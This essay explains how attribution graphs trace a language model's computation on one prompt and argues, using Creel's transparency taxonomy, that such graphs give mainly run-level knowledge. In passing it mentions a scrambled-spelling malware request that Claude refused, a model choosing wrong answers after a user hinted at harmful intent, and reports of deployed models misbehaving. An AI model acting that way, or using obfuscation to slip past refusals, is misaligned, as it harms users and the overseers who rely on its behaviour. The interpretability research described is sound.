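# What an attribution graph for one prompt shows about a language model's algorithm

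## How an attribution graph explains one output

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for pieces of internal activity that a person can often label, such as "the word Digital" or "about to write a D", and its arrows show how strongly each piece increased or decreased the activity of later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), building on earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals as well as its outputs.

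Each graph covers a single prompt. Someone who has studied the graph for one acronym knows a good deal about how the model arrived at that acronym, but may not know how the model writes acronyms in general. The philosopher Kathleen Creel calls knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion "run transparency" and knowledge of which algorithm it carries out "functional transparency." Which of the two an attribution graph gives depends a lot on what researchers put into the graph and what they hold fixed while making it.

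### Inside a language model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model turns each one into a long list of numbers called its embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

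Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several heads computes how much to draw on each earlier position (its attention pattern) and what to copy from there. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the numbers at that position by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values that the nonlinear function produces are the model's neurons.

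Both parts add their output to a running total at that position, called the residual stream, and later layers read from that total. Layer 15 can therefore use layer 3's output directly, without the layers in between having to pass it on.

Nonlinear steps make tracing hard. It is easy to tell how much each term contributes to a plain sum, but if a nonlinear function comes in between, one term's contribution depends on the values of the others, and there are many reasonable ways to divide up the credit. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by replacing the MLPs with a substitute that is easier to interpret and freezing the attention patterns.

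### Neurons and features

Many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common, which makes neurons poor units for such a diagram. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. On this account, the right unit is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular combination of neuron values, which researchers call a feature. They find features by training a second network on the model's activity, with a penalty that lets only a few features be active at once. Many of the resulting features match a concept a person can name.

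Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and can study networks without a learned stand-in. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report supporting measurements from a recent open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

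Ameisen and colleagues point out that one could build attribution graphs from neurons instead of features, although features scored better than neurons on every metric in their comparison. They used a small research model and different tests from Goodfire's, so which unit is best is still an open question. Most of the literature discusses graphs that use features.

### The replacement model

The method begins with a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate an MLP layer: it takes the same input and tries to give the same output, but with few active features in between. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ. The activations of the features at that layer are

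a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

where W_enc(ℓ) is a matrix with one row per feature, the feature's encoder vector, and JumpReLU is a function that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

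The columns of the W_dec matrices are the features' decoder vectors. Training reduces both the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output and the penalty that keeps features sparse. The team trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Their normalised reconstruction errors were about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively.

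Letting features write across layers reduces repetition in the graph. Models often amplify the same information over several layers, and an ordinary transcoder for each layer represents every repetition as a separate feature. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. Shorter graphs are easier to read, but they may omit part of the model's computation. The single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, and if the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph does not show it.

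The replacement model is the original with every MLP swapped for its reconstruction. When it runs on its own, with attention working as usual, small reconstruction errors in early layers feed into later layers and grow. The best replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same top token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model that gives a different answer half the time cannot explain a particular answer of the original.

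### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record, at every layer and position, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. They add these differences to the replacement model as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream) at the values they had in the original model on this prompt.

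The local replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, in both its internal activations and its output. This match doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate, because the constants supply whatever the transcoder missed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

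The construction makes every step linear except each feature's own threshold, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits, and error nodes, which stand for the recorded gaps. An error node has arrows going out and none coming in, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past one. In one case, when someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but the team could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

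### What an edge measures

The strength of the arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much the target's input changes per unit of source activation. This weight is the total contribution of all linear routes between the two features. Each route starts at one of the source's decoder vectors, runs along the residual stream or through frozen attention heads, and ends at the target's encoder vector.

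Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream has only two dimensions. The source responds to the word "Digital" and has an activation of 4. The target sits at the last position of the prompt and promotes the letter D. The source writes the vector (0.5, 0.25) and the target reads along (1, 0.5), so their dot product is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. The only route from source to target goes through one attention head, which gives 0.8 of its attention to "Digital" and copies the vector unchanged. Then w = 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and the edge is the source's activation times w, which is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

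Suppose a feature for "in an acronym" contributes 1.5 to the same target, another feature contributes −0.4, and an error node contributes 0.2. The target's input is 2 + 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 3.3. If the threshold is 1, the target is active at 3.3, and the graph shows the exact contribution of each source.

The numbers would differ on another prompt. If "Digital" had an activation of 1, the edge would shrink to 0.5, and if a head gave the word half as much attention, the edge would halve. Only routes that run entirely through the residual stream have the same weight on every prompt, and researchers call these connection strengths global weights.

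### Pruning

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the nodes that matter most for the output. They rescale the absolute values of the edges entering each node to sum to 1. In the invented case, the absolute values sum to 4.1, and "Digital" accounts for 2 ÷ 4.1, or about 0.49, of the input to the D feature. If the D feature accounts for 0.3 of the input to the output logit, the path from "Digital" through D has a strength of 0.49 × 0.3, or about 0.15. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With the rescaled edges in a matrix M, the influence of every node on every other is M + M² + M³ + …, which equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

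By default, the pruning algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. The number of edges falls about 500-fold.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their cut-offs as arbitrary, and the choice affects both the graph's size and its completeness score. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources that the graph displays, with errors and pruned nodes counting against it. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", a lenient cut-off of 0.95 kept 236 nodes and gave a score of 0.87. The default of 0.8 kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70, and a cut-off of 0.7 kept 27 nodes and gave a score of 0.58.

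### An acronym, from graph to test

The main worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot have memorised the acronym and has to assemble it.

Even after pruning, several features in the graph have similar roles. Three are active on the word "Digital" but respond to different capitalisation and contexts. For this prompt, those differences matter less than the word's first letter, D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore group them into a supernode, which they treat as a unit. They do this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed, and the right grouping depends on the prompt. On a prompt about digital cameras, for example, the same three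 features might belong in separate groups.

When features are grouped into supernodes, the graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word activate others that promote its first letter in the correct slot, such as "say D_" or "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. Some of these combine in a "say DA_" group, and the paths meet in "say DAG", which raises the output's score. Each word group also has a direct edge to the output, which passes only through attention heads. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym has already begun with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mostly by shaping the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

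The graph describes the local replacement model, so the team tested whether it also holds for the original model by intervening on the original. They set the features in one supernode at a time to the negative of their normal values, kept the attention patterns fixed, and measured the effect on the other supernodes and the output. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. The "say DA_" supernode changed when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph.

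Some of this agreement is to be expected, because an edge measures a linear effect with attention frozen, and the experiment freezes attention too. The first step downstream of an intervention is therefore almost certain to match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the knock-on effects as the real test. Suppressing "Digital" also changes "say DA_", which is much better evidence for the graph than the weakening of "say D_". They also tuned the interventions, choosing for each supernode the range of layers where intervening hurt the output most and adjusting the strength. Reversing "say _A", which contains a single feature, barely changed the output until they pushed the feature to −5 times its normal value. The tests therefore support the direction of the edges much better than their size.

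A graph can also imply that parts of a computation are independent of each other. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence, the graph shows two parallel paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other runs from the name and promotes basketball. If the paths are parallel, knocking out one should damage the output but leave the other path mostly intact, and experiments confirmed this. The labels are less precise than the diagram suggests, though. The supernode for the name includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

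### How well graphs predict interventions

Case studies can make a method look better than it is, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks on the 18-layer model. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph one at a time and measured how much the activation of each downstream feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features matter most to which others, but a rank correlation does not test whether the graph gets the size of the effects right.

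A stricter check compares the two models as wholes. The researchers perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, then measured how similar the resulting changes were at each later layer. After one layer, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the changes point in the same direction. The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the changes diverged gradually, while their size could become very inaccurate, perhaps because the local model freezes the normalisation that would otherwise limit it. This is a serious weakness for explanations with many steps, because each step may hold locally while the effect of the first step on the last remains uncertain.

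The replacement model may reach the same outputs as the original through different computations, so a graph is a hypothesis about the original model until interventions on that model have tested it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this possible difference in computations as an open problem.

### Who uses the method now

The method spread quickly once outsiders could run it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library that participants in the company's fellowship programme wrote with the group Decode Research. The library generates attribution graphs for small open models, at first Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and lets users change feature values to test what the graphs show. People without the hardware can make graphs on a public website, Neuronpedia, which announced new circuit-tracing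 tools in January 2026. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted over 7,000 graphs on the site, writing for a group from five organisations that had reproduced or extended the method. They report that the replications recovered many of the original findings, but that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the path they want to follow.

Much of the later technical work tries to explain the attention patterns that attribution graphs freeze. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features alter attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user hints at a harmful purpose and the model then picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaced the attention layers of GPT-2, a small older model, with transcoders, so that features can explain where the model attends as well as what it copies.

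The large laboratories have meanwhile become less committed to the goal that attribution graphs were meant to serve. During 2025, Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, as Smith and seven co-authors explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team followed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to decompose models completely into interpretable parts, but over the past year has moved towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. Some of its newer tools are much simpler than an attribution graph. The J++ lens, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, reads out the concepts that a model is representing at each layer using a single linear map for that layer, which is the same for every prompt.

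Explaining single episodes is still important despite this shift. One reason Lindsey gives is the growing number of cases in which Claude and other systems have misbehaved, some of them involving real people and computer systems. People investigating such a case often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted in that particular run.

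## Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel developed her distinctions for scientific computing in general, before attribution graphs existed. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) discusses the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. Some physicists were considering deep learning for this job, while others worried that nobody could then reconstruct why the software had kept one collision and discarded another.

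Some philosophers had concluded that science must accept such opacity. Paul Humphreys argued in 2004 that researchers who cannot remove it should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error, treating the inside as a black box. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg were similarly pessimistic about climate models in 2010. Creel thinks they gave up too early. On some leading accounts, a scientific explanation has to identify parts and the causal relations among them, and the inputs and outputs of a black box do not reveal these. Transparency also helps people find artifacts, which are results that a system's designers did not expect or want. This matters most when the only way to check a result is to compute it.

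Creel proposes that transparency comes in three kinds, so researchers can pursue one when they can't achieve the others. She is concerned with opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access to the system, not opacity caused by trade secrets or a user's lack of training.

### The definitions and their examples

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Someone who has it knows the high-level, logical rules by which the system turns an input into an output.

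Her main example of a program without it is a climate model. Modellers assemble such models from sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, vegetation and so on, then add kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical motivation, to make the pieces work together. They can't justify a kludge as, say, a better treatment of raindrop formation; they added it because the model broke without it. The kludges may have changed the model's algorithm, even though the model may still appear to follow a tidy one.

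Machine learning can produce the same kind of opacity without any kludges. In genetic programming, software creates programs by mutating and recombining the most successful ones, and people may know what class of algorithm the resulting program uses without knowing the algorithm. Creel adds that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. She uses "functional transparency" for knowledge of either, and encourages others to subdivide her categories where that helps.

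Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. It requires understanding how the code as written produces the program's result, not just being able to read the code. For example, a scientist may know that a program integrates a function but not that the library routine it calls handles some types of data in an unexpected way. The routine may then return a wrong number without an error message. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found a similar problem in cosmology when they implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The comparison uncovered coding errors, and the two versions agreed fully only after further checks on details such as the accuracy of the integration. Cosmologists had not known about the integration errors before.

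Run transparency is knowledge of how a program actually ran in a particular instance, including the hardware and the input data. Creel's hardware example is a telescope that a balloon carries high into the atmosphere to measure faint background radiation. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescope's electronics and corrupt the data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal that this had happened.

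Her example for input data is the risk scores that some American courts consult when setting bail or sentencing. These scores often draw on a person's number of prior arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the scores carry that bias into the sentence. Detecting this bias requires knowing how the data were collected, how they are distributed and how the software uses them. This is much more than a record of one run, since the same bias affects many defendants' scores. Creel's category therefore includes where data come from as well as what happens in a particular run.

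Creel compares functional transparency to the second of the levels at which the vision scientist David Marr analysed information processing, "representation and algorithm", and run transparency to the third, "hardware implementation". Marr was writing about perception, not transparency.

### Why tracing one path is not enough

Humphreys counted a process as transparent when people can break it into modular steps, each acceptable alone and in combination with the others. He imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine every step. Creel replies that people can study the code and logs after a run has finished, so speed is not the real obstacle. Length is a more serious obstacle, because checking every case in a long computer-aided proof line by line could take more than a lifetime. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton addressed this in 2016 by calling a model simulatable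 if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to step through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time.

Creel's objection applies to both criteria:

1. On either criterion, a person shows that a system is transparent by stepping through the process that connects one input to one output.
2. A system can have a few simple paths even when most of it is too complex to understand. An input that immediately triggers an error message is her example.
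3. Someone could therefore trace a simple path successfully and know almost nothing about the rest of the system. Whether the system counted as transparent would depend on "the luck of the simplest path".
4. So tracing one path is not sufficient for the transparency of the whole.

Creel grants that such a trace improves our knowledge, and calls it a weaker form of transparency. She also thinks it is reasonable to assess the transparency of single predictions separately from the model's transparency, "but one cannot stand in for the other".

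Two standard sorting methods, which are not among Creel's examples, show that one trace may not identify the algorithm that produced it. Bubble sort sweeps through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and stops after a sweep with no swaps. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and moves it back past any larger items. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, both compare 1 with 2, then 2 with 3, then 3 with 4, and stop without swapping anything. Even a complete record of the comparisons and swaps in that run doesn't show which algorithm was used. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, both begin with the same two swaps and reach 3, 2, 4, 1. Bubble sort then compares 4 with 1, whereas insertion sort compares 3 with 2.

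The test could instead require that a person be able to trace every path, and Creel notes that Lipton may have meant this all along. She accepts that this would be a better test of the whole system, but she thinks the ability to trace every path depends on knowledge of the system, so a collection of traces cannot replace that knowledge. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can go through them one at a time. To follow every possible path and know that none is missing, a person needs a map of the program's parts and how they interact, which is structural transparency.

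The premise that there are infinitely many inputs is false for a language model with a maximum prompt length, but there are still too many to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, so anyone who wants to know what the model does in general has to reason from a sample.

In later work, Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, also argues that this approach is too narrow. For Beisbart, a process is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Someone could know all the relevant elements and still find this difficult.

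### Neural networks

Creel begins her assessment of neural networks with the simplest one, the original perceptron from 1958. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and returns one if the total passes a threshold and zero otherwise. Mathematicians have proved results about what such a device can do and learn, but these rarely carry over to modern deep networks, which have many more layers and mix different kinds of unit.

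Someone with the input and weights of a smaller deep network could still calculate each neuron's response, layer by layer, and predict how the network will classify an image. Creel accepts that in this sense we can know how the code realises the algorithm. But an observer could not learn from this calculation why the network classified the image correctly, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network classifies images differently. Creel concludes that we know how the learning algorithm works but not how the learned "algorithm" produces its result, so we lack functional transparency.

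The quotation marks around the second "algorithm" are hers. A programmer usually has an algorithm in mind and writes code to carry it out, but nobody wrote down the rules that a trained network follows, so there is no original specification to compare the network with. She also says that the reasons remain unclear "without further analysis", and she is describing a bare trace through thousands of neurons. She has not shown that better units of analysis, such as the features in an attribution graph, would be no more informative.

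Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, makes much the same point without using Creel's categories. A model can be opaque even when we know the rule each computational element follows and how it interacts with the others, because the interactions are too complex. Greif's second source of opacity is that computers are universal. The same basic operations can model almost anything, and different sets of operations can perform the same higher-level function. Greif compares the elements of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which carry no meaning until they form words. Simplifying a network would reduce the complexity, but it would not by itself show what the network's operations represent.

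### How far the three kinds come apart

Creel holds that the three kinds are dissociable, meaning a person can have any one without the others. For example, programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages and with different arrangements of parts, so a person can know the algorithm without knowing how a particular program is put together. A person who knows both the algorithm and the code can still be unaware that a cosmic ray flipped a bit.

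Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map is a well-known case of the second sort. They used a computer to produce it, and no human can survey it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) applies Creel's terms to their program. Mathematicians know which algorithm the program carries out and how, which gives them reason, though not conclusive reason, to trust a run that they cannot inspect in practice. The paper argues that deep learning, unlike traditional computing, does not give mathematicians this kind of transparency.

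Going from structure to function is harder than going the other way. Humphreys expected that decomposing a model into acceptable steps would lead to an explicit algorithm. Creel replies that a model can easily be decomposed without revealing its algorithm. Most code in object-oriented languages is already divided into functions, each with a specific task, but a person can know every function without seeing how they combine to produce the overall behaviour.

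This is a good reply to Humphreys, but it doesn't fully separate knowledge of the code's structure from knowledge of the algorithm. Creel defines structural transparency as knowing how the code realises an algorithm, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without knowing which algorithm it is. Her argument does show that someone can have partial structural knowledge, such as a list of modules or a line-by-line trace, without knowing the algorithm.

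Her argument against Lenhard and Winsberg has a different weakness. They say that people understand a climate model when they can identify how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. Creel regards this as a version of structural transparency and denies that it brings understanding of the algorithm. She offers Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections as a parallel. In that model, a strong economy gets the party in power re-elected. Its predictive success can be traced to one component, the economy, yet political scientists found it unsatisfying because it did not explain why the economy has this effect. But Fair's model is a statistical equation that anyone can read. It leaves voters' behavior unexplained, and a person could know its algorithm perfectly without understanding that behavior.

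### LIME and DeepDream

Creel tests her taxonomy on two methods that researchers were already using to make machine learning less opaque, and her classifications are surprising given her definitions.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains single decisions. It treats the classifier as a black box and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions around one input. For a system that diagnoses patients, it might show that sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue led to a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as a type of functional transparency. She says LIME provides the parts of the algorithm that the system used for that decision, though not the whole algorithm. In her view, it does not contribute to structural or run transparency.

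There are two difficulties with saying that LIME provides functional transparency. Creel defined functional transparency as knowledge of the whole, but LIME describes the neighbourhood of one input. One could answer that functional transparency comes in degrees, and Creel does speak of "partial transparency" elsewhere. The more serious difficulty is that LIME's description may not match any part of the algorithm.

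Suppose a program squares its input. Near 3, multiplying the input by 6 and subtracting 9 approximates the output well. For 3.1, the program gives 9.61 and the approximation gives 9.6, but for 0 the program gives 0 and the approximation gives −9. Even near 3, the program never multiplies by 6 and subtracts 9. Creel acknowledges that LIME's linear model also differs from what the program does. The original diagnostic system never builds a linear model out of discrete symptoms, and she calls LIME's account an "ersatz explanation" wrapped around the true functioning of the program. If so, LIME provides knowledge of the system's local behaviour, which it is a stretch to call knowledge of its algorithm.

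Such explanations may still be worth having. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, grants that the field has often given up completeness, and even realism, for explanations people can follow, and defends this as broadly the right approach. The philosopher Will Fleisher proposes judging these methods by the understanding they produce. One can accept either position and still deny that LIME reveals an algorithm.

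The other method, Google's DeepDream, produces pictures of what an image classifier responds to. Researchers started with random noise and repeatedly altered it, keeping the changes that made the network more likely to classify it as a dumbbell. The resulting images showed dumbbells and the forearms and biceps lifting them. The researchers suspected that the training data included no dumbbells without arms. Creel classifies this as run transparency because the pictures revealed features of the training data, and of the algorithm trained on it, that would have been hard to discover from the network's outputs alone.

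This too is an awkward fit, because run transparency was supposed to concern a particular instance, and the dumbbell pictures show what raises the network's score for a whole category rather than explaining any particular classification. Creel says that they support a high-level understanding of which features the algorithm uses, which sounds much more like functional transparency. Her classification makes better sense if the program is the learning algorithm. Training is then one long run, the training images are its input data, and DeepDream reveals something about that run. If the program is instead the trained classifier, the same pictures provide partial knowledge of its general rules.

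Creel thus puts the method that explains one decision under functional transparency and the method that describes a whole category under run transparency. This is probably because her scheme combines level of description, which ranges from abstract rules through code to hardware and data, with scope, meaning whether the knowledge covers one case or all of them. She defines functional transparency as high-level and wide in scope, and run transparency as low-level and limited to a single instance. LIME's explanations are high-level but cover a single case, a combination that fits neither definition. Creel evidently classified LIME by level. Anyone who applies her terms to a new method has to say whether they are classifying it by level or by scope.

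### Refinements and criticisms

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, say outright that Creel's taxonomy is not detailed enough. They replace her levels with five:

- the functions that the system computes
- the procedures for computing them, usually described as transitions between states
- the algorithms, as explicit rules
- the programs that implement those rules
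- the physical execution of the programs on hardware

They also distinguish between the training sample, the training engine and the learned model in a machine learning system. The sample can itself be opaque, and the five levels apply to the engine and the model.

These divisions would resolve most of the difficulty with Creel's two cases. The discovery about arms and dumbbells makes the training sample more transparent, and need not be called knowledge of a run. LIME's list of symptoms approximately describes the function that the learned model computes near one input, but not the model's procedures or rules. Creel's scheme has no separate level for such knowledge, because its highest level is the algorithm.

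Facchini and Termine's main objection, however, is that Creel looks only at the inner workings of a system. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a simple decision tree just as opaque as a deep network, since neither describes the biological mechanism. Facchini and Termine call this link opacity, and Fair's election model has the same kind of gap. Their objection is reasonable as a point about using AI in science, but it does not count against Creel's account of what it takes to know a program's algorithm.

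In the most recent discussion, *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. They treat transparency as a relation between a system and a question, such as a candidate's question about why they were rejected. They ask whether the structure of the decision process is enough to settle the question or whether the answer requires information about a particular implementation or trace. They say that this distinction overlaps only partly with Creel's taxonomy, and that what they call "structural" is often closer to her functional transparency when the component is computational. They leave out whether the person asking could understand the answer, which is central for Creel, who objects that people can have all of a neural network's numbers and still not understand the result.

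## The view that a graph shows one run and no more

If we classify transparency by scope, an attribution graph provides what Creel calls run transparency, because it describes how a model processed one prompt. A sceptic can add that it provides nothing more, and that no graph, however detailed, shows by itself which algorithm the model follows.

Nobody seems to have published this argument. The closest link between Creel and circuit tracing appears to be *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on mechanistic interpretability that lists her article among its references. The argument follows quite directly from her text, though:

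1. Functional transparency requires knowledge of the whole system.
2. As Creel argued, tracing one path through a system does not provide that knowledge.
3. An attribution graph traces paths for one input only, and researchers build it by fixing parts of the model at the values they had on that input.
4. A graph therefore provides knowledge of one run, and any general claim about the algorithm needs evidence from elsewhere.

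Step 2 would apply even to a complete trace. Step 3 strengthens the case, because a graph omits things that a complete trace would include.

The method's developers make similarly limited claims for it. Anthropic wrote that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind "a particular output". Ameisen and colleagues hope to find circuits whose parts and connections hold on every input, but concede that they are "only offering a locally valid attribution graph". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call their case studies "existence proofs", or evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and they suspect but cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes, so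 even taken together the published graphs are a poor guide to what happens on a typical prompt.

### Frozen attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers already knew roughly how small transformers do this. An attention head called an induction head attends to a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and copies it. Here the current word is "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally", which followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the output. It shows that the model copied the name, but not how the model found it.

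The model's rule would show in that search. One model might copy the most recent name, and another might copy whatever followed the last "Aunt". Both could have the same attention pattern and the same edges on this prompt, so a reader can't tell them apart from a graph with frozen attention. But if the first sentence had ended "Aunt Sally and her neighbour Tom", the first model would output "Tom" and the second "Sally".

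Ameisen and colleagues give a second example, in which a user asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B, and the graph traces this to a feature for text that follows "(b)". The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team investigated further and found three features that seem to fire on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They write that frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

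Four months later, the same group filled part of this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes for each pair of positions before it settles on an attention pattern. The score depends on the residual stream at the position that is looking (q), the residual stream at the position it might look at (k), and a matrix W that belongs to the head. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

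score(q, k) = sum over all pairs (i, j) of aᵢ(q) · aⱼ(k) · (vᵢ · W vⱼ), plus terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ(q) is the activation of feature i at position q, and vᵢ is that feature's direction. Researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most.

In the "Sally" case, the heads that copy the name appear to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with the titles before them. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what the copying heads could match, the model gave generic aunt names instead of "Sally". For the multiple-choice question, the team found heads that tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Moving the "correct answer" features from one option to another supported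 this account.

This is a big improvement, because the graph can now include the search. But it still leaves out some of what happens in the same run. A head's attention pattern depends on how the scores for different positions compare, so the score for one position cannot explain it. Suppose a head gives one position a score of 3 and another a score of 1. The standard formula turns these into about 88% and 12% of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first position gets only 50%, although its own score has not changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for every position, but they have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. They also could not fully trace how the "correct answer" features arose from the question, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

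Graphs made with the new method are also still largely specific to their prompts. The list of important pairs explains only one attention pattern, because the activations change from prompt to prompt even though the matrix W does not. The team labels heads by their role on the prompt and does not expect them to play only that role elsewhere. To make the calculation manageable, the team also replaced the transcoder features with features of the residual stream at each layer. This makes effects that pass through the MLPs nonlinear, and the team warns that the attributions may be highly "local" to the prompt.

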